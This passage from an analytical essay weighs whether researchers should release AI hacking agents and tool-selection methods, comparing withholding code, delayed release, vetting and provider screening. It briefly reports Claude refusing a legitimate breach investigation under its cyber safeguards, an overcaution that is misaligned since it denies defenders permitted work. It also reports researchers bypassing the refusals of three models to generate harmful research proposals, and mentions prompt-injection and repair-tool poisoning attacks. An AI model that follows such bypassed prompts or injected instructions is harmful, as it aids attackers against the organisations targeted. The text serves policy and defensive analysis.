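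"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Many AI misuses exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Happe and colleagues explain why the more favourable conditions of computer security mostly don't apply to offensive agents, even though these agents attack software. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the vendor and wait for the patch. But an agent looks for whatever flaws its target has, so there is no particular vendor to warn, and no single patch makes the agent harmless. For agents that carry out scientific research, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the balance between offence and defence as unsettled, because the same system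 can speed up both and no public benchmark compares them.

### Marginal risk in two cases

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step test of marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for code too. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, lists existing defences, looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

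They applied the test themselves in February 2024 and judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They rated the software risk low partly because they lacked evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That reason is much less reassuring now, because the operator with 12 agents used locally run models without safety training to attack organisations.

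The table applies the test to a general tool-selection method, such as CITA, and to a complete offensive agent, such as ARTEX.

| Step | Tool-selection method | Complete offensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal improves a hacking agent they already have | A criminal with little skill attacks many organisations |
| Existing risk | Current agents already choose tools fairly well | Several free frameworks are available |
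| Existing defences | Whatever stops the agent that uses the method | Patching and monitoring, which may be too slow |
| Evidence of added risk | Results on hacking tasks with and without the method, which authors seldom have | Comparison with a plain coding agent and rival frameworks |
| Ease of new defences | No defence specific to the method | Detection rules and decoys, until someone changes the code |
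| Uncertainty | Whether the gain carries over to hacking | How many attackers will adopt it, and what newer models will add |

The tool-selection method probably adds little risk, because someone who can retrain its scoring model for hacking has other options. The offensive agent is harder to judge. It may add little capability if free alternatives exist, but it can still add risk by being more convenient to use. ARTEX, for example, became the most widely deployed framework even though it had several free alternatives.

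The two accounts conflict when similar tools are already available. Under the marginal-risk test, a developer releasing a sixth free hacking framework could argue that it adds little risk because attackers already have five. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside, since every developer could make it, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The marginal-risk test is better for estimating the effect of a single release, while the field-wide question is more suitable for conferences and funders because their rules affect many releases.

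### Openness and restraint

Neither account weighs the risk of misuse against the wider benefits of a release, so a method could fail both tests and still be worth publishing. One benefit is replication. Two groups got very different results from versions of Cochise on the same simulated network, and public code makes it possible to find out why. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosted models make replication harder, because companies regularly retire them and safety filters block some legitimate research. *Autonomous Research Agents* also cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that evaluators overlook more dangers when their access is restricted.

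Free agents also help organisations that can't afford professional testing, and access can matter in an emergency. Happe and colleagues recount that Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, but Claude refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model.

The main argument for restraint is that authors can't reverse a release, and what they released keeps getting more capable. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds good safeguards into a penetration-testing agent. Later, a user connects a newer model that can get around them. The agent is now more dangerous, though the developer changed nothing and couldn't prevent it. They think it would be wrong to blame the developer for a danger nobody could reasonably have anticipated. By late 2026, however, developers can reasonably be expected to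 anticipate better models.

Attackers may also have a cost advantage. Happe and colleagues cite research on malicious bug reports that trick automated repair tools into adding flaws. In that research, attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending.

They don't claim to resolve the conflict between reproducibility and gated access. They favour open-weight models in general, but recommend that developers of models with offensive abilities keep the weights private and check their customers' identities. Researchers who work on attack and defence together should restrict access to the attacking components. However, a team that can't get the code can't rerun the experiment. Confidential review, which USENIX allows, partly addresses this by letting reviewers check that the code works, although other teams still can't build on it.

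### Withholding code that a model can rebuild

Authors can withhold their code, their prompts or both. This stops people who can run a finished tool but can't build one. It doesn't stop anyone who can rebuild the tool from the paper, and AI models are making that easier.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024. The agents had clarifications from the papers' authors but not the original code, so they had to write their own. A language model graded their work against 8,316 requirements. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for people with doctorates in machine learning after 48 hours of work.

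A cheaper variant grades the code without running it, and o1 scored 43.4% on that. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published newer scores on the same variant: 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max. A different model did the grading, so the comparison with o1's 2025 score is approximate, but the change of grader is unlikely to explain scores about twice as high. Alibaba has also released the weights underlying Qwen3.8-Max, so people can probably get much of this ability without going through a provider that screens them.

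Code that looks right may still fail to reproduce a result. In 2025, o1's scores on the two variants had a correlation of only 0.48, and the best-fitting line was

full score = 0.45 × code score + 0.05

On that line, a code score of 93% corresponds to a full score of about 47%. The line was fitted to one much weaker model, so it is unreliable for current ones, but it shows why a 93% code score doesn't mean that a model can reproduce 93% of published results. The papers also date from 2024, so newer models may have seen the original code in training.

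*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a harder test, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had 60 minutes and one graphics processor for each paper. Their scores were far from perfect. Recent papers were harder to replicate than older ones, and papers on language models were among the hardest. A paper introducing a new agent method is likely to fall into both groups, so withholding its code may do more to prevent replication than the PaperBench scores suggest.

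But an attacker doesn't have to stop after an hour. The Decoder describes a run in which Qwen3.8-Max worked for about 125 hours on a paper about selecting training data. Without any starter code, it wrote 7,600 lines and reproduced all six main results. It then tried 18 ideas for improving the method and beat the original method by 2.7 points on a mathematics benchmark. Alibaba chose this example to advertise the model, so it probably shows the model at its best.

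If a paper describes its method fully, withholding the code may now delay a capable attacker by only days. The delay is probably longer for a complete offensive agent, because its reliability depends on many small implementation details that papers leave out, such as the tested interfaces to 38 security programs in PentestGPT v2. A hosted model may also refuse to rebuild an attack tool, but a request to rebuild a tool-selection method gives no grounds for refusal.

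### Turning benign papers into harmful proposals

An attacker also needs an idea for how to misuse the research, and models can supply one. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) selected 51 papers on language technology that they considered open to misuse. They bypassed the refusals of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model turn every paper into a harmful research proposal that reused the paper's data, methods or tools. For example, one paper presented a way to measure bias in language models so that developers could make them fairer. GPT-4.1 proposed using the method to find biases that tests miss and exploit them for covert manipulation.

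The same three models then scored all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness, and their scores differed considerably. GPT-4.1's average overall scores were between 4.39 and 4.48, depending on which model had written the proposals, while Gemini's were between 3.54 and 3.79 and Grok-3's were in between. GPT-4.1's scores may be higher partly because it missed flaws. For example, the other two models caught that one proposal didn't name its dataset, but GPT-4.1 did not. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people still need to judge misuse risk themselves.

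Nobody carried out the proposals, and the models invented the expected results. The study therefore shows that models can write plausible harmful plans, but not that the plans would work. It is also unclear how much the source papers contributed. In a pilot, models produced a harmful proposal from a question the researchers had written themselves, which suggests that a source paper may not be essential.

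Even so, the findings weaken the case for preventing misuse by restricting sensitive papers. The papers studied had ordinary aims and came from five areas, including information retrieval and fairness, so a rule broad enough to cover them all would restrict much of the field.

### Delaying release and choosing recipients

Authors who plan to release everything can do it in stages. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tests defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Its author released the test software and method but held back the full set of attacks until the archival version was public. A delay blocks attackers only temporarily, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. This delay was tied to publication, so it could end before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Waiting for a particular fix would be more useful, but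 no such fix exists for a general offensive agent.

Models also keep improving during the delay. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. If authors test a framework with a leading model and release it six months later, open-weight models of similar ability may come out at about the same time.

Researchers can also send code only to approved people. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built to study disinformation, at first shared the larger model's weights only with researchers who emailed to ask. This discourages casual misuse and still allows replication. But a university team can do little to check identities or monitor recipients, and any recipient can pass the files on. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 release of its first LLaMA model as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A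 team could prevent copying by running the agent on its own server, but it would have to pay for the server, secure it and monitor its users.

### Warning providers and publishing defences

In Happe and Cito's audit, nine of the 54 papers reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned telling the provider. Researchers on three other papers had contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito want researchers to treat a bypass like a software flaw, by telling the provider first and allowing time for a fix. Fixing a hosted model protects people from attacks that rely on that weakness, but similar weaknesses may remain, and the fix doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model. Researchers who develop a general tool-selection method will usually have nothing to report, because the method works without evading any safeguard.

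Authors can also publish advice on defending against their agent. Seventeen of the 54 papers did so, but only four gave advice specific to AI agents, such as traps that keep an automated attacker busy. The others recommended general measures, which are still relevant because most of these agents use known attacks. However, many organisations already know they should install updates but lack the staff to do it quickly.

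Specific defences can lose their value once attackers study them. Grover's developers used their own detector to filter out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the developers trained the detector on many such examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. The decoys that fooled ARTEX could also become less effective if attackers studied them.

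### Screening by model providers

Providers of hosted models can still refuse requests and close accounts after a framework has spread, when withholding its code no longer works. This only stops attackers who connect the framework to a hosted model. The main difficulty is telling attackers from legitimate testers, since both ask an agent to find and exploit flaws.

Providers can reduce this problem by verifying users' identities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Under the default rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, models refuse clearly malicious requests and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. These safeguards can also disrupt legitimate security work, but defenders who verify their identity encounter fewer refusals.

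The most permissive access is by invitation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, this model was for a small group of highly verified defenders, while OpenAI recommended the standard GPT-5.5 for most security work. Verified users still could not use the models to steal credentials, deploy malware, hide inside a system or attack third parties without permission. OpenAI also said it would require phishing-resistant logins from 1 June, which should make approved accounts harder to steal.

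Anthropic limited public access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after reporting that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave selected companies access for defensive work, and the White House opposed its plan to give more companies access. Anthropic has since released stronger models and may have changed its access terms.

A model can benefit the public even when access to it is restricted. Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Happe and colleagues attribute 271 of the fixes in a single Firefox release to Mythos Preview. Anyone who installed the update benefited without access to the model.

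### Open-weight models and resold access

Screening fails if the attacker can run an open-weight model instead. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this fairly small open-weight model matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Willison has run it on a laptop. The index measures general ability, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equally good at hacking. The strongest hosted models are still well ahead.

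Users of very large open-weight models are easier to screen than users of small ones. The full weights of the largest Qwen3.8 model take up about 4.89 terabytes, according to Vercel, which sells access to it. Storing each of its 2.4 trillion parameters in four bits would reduce this to about 1.2 terabytes, still far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people will therefore rent the model from a hosting company. Hosting companies could screen their customers even though Alibaba can't, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't.

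When a company resells access to other providers' models, those providers may see only the reseller's account, which makes it hard to check users' identities or connect one attacker's requests. Resellers have legitimate customers too, such as Chen and colleagues, who reached several commercial models this way for their benchmark. A provider can cut off resellers that refuse to identify their users, but a criminal reseller will lie and open new accounts. Attackers can also steal credentials, as they did in the ARTEX operation that Amazon investigated. Phishing-resistant logins make such theft harder, but they don't stop an approved user from selling access.

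### Who passes the vetting

Vetting tends to favour established institutions. A security company can show a provider its registration and client list, while an independent researcher may have neither. Happe and colleagues warn that gatekeepers could restrict access unfairly. They also point out that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, which leaves researchers elsewhere dependent on foreign firms and governments.

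OpenAI has said it wants to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, to give access to legitimate users, large and small. According to Axios, it planned in April to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a limited initial rollout of the more permissive model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Individuals could join the programme, but the more permissive model was harder to get.

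A stricter check can exclude many honest people for each criminal it stops. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 are criminals and 900 are honest researchers without an employer in security. If the provider demands a reference from such an employer, it might turn away 90 of the criminals, but it would also turn away all 900 independent researchers, or ten for every criminal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage each criminal could do, and on whether they could do much the same damage with an open-weight model.

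The disadvantage to outsiders is smaller when approved users fix software that everyone shares, as Mozilla did, but larger for organisations with custom systems, because nobody else will test those. Providers could reduce the disadvantage with an appeals process and a fast route for organisations under attack, which would have helped Hugging Face.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Who acts | Tool-selection method | Complete offensive agent |
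|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold code or prompts | Authors | Little protection, because models can often rebuild it, and a real cost to replication | Stops unskilled attackers and delays others |
| Delay release | Authors | Rarely useful, because defenders have nothing specific to fix | Useful only if defenders have a specific task to finish |
| Vet recipients | Authors | Usually too much trouble for the risk | Useful until someone leaks the code |
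| Warn model providers | Authors, then providers | Relevant only if the research exposed a weak safeguard | Important if the agent evades safeguards, but no help with open-weight models |
| Publish defences | Authors | Usually no specific defence to publish | Useful until attackers adapt |
| Screen users and requests | Model providers | Can't single out the method, but can block harmful uses of it | Effective for hosted models, but weak against open-weight models and resold or stolen access |

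Full release is reasonable for most tool-selection methods. An exception would be a method that makes a small open-weight model much better at hacking, since no provider could screen the model's users. In that case, researchers might publish the idea and results but withhold any version already trained on hacking tasks.

A complete offensive agent justifies more restraint, and the measures work better together. Its developers could publish the results and general design, let reviewers run the code in confidence, share it with a few vetted teams, and release detection rules to everyone. A skilled group might still rebuild the agent, but many of the people who installed ARTEX probably could not have built it themselves.
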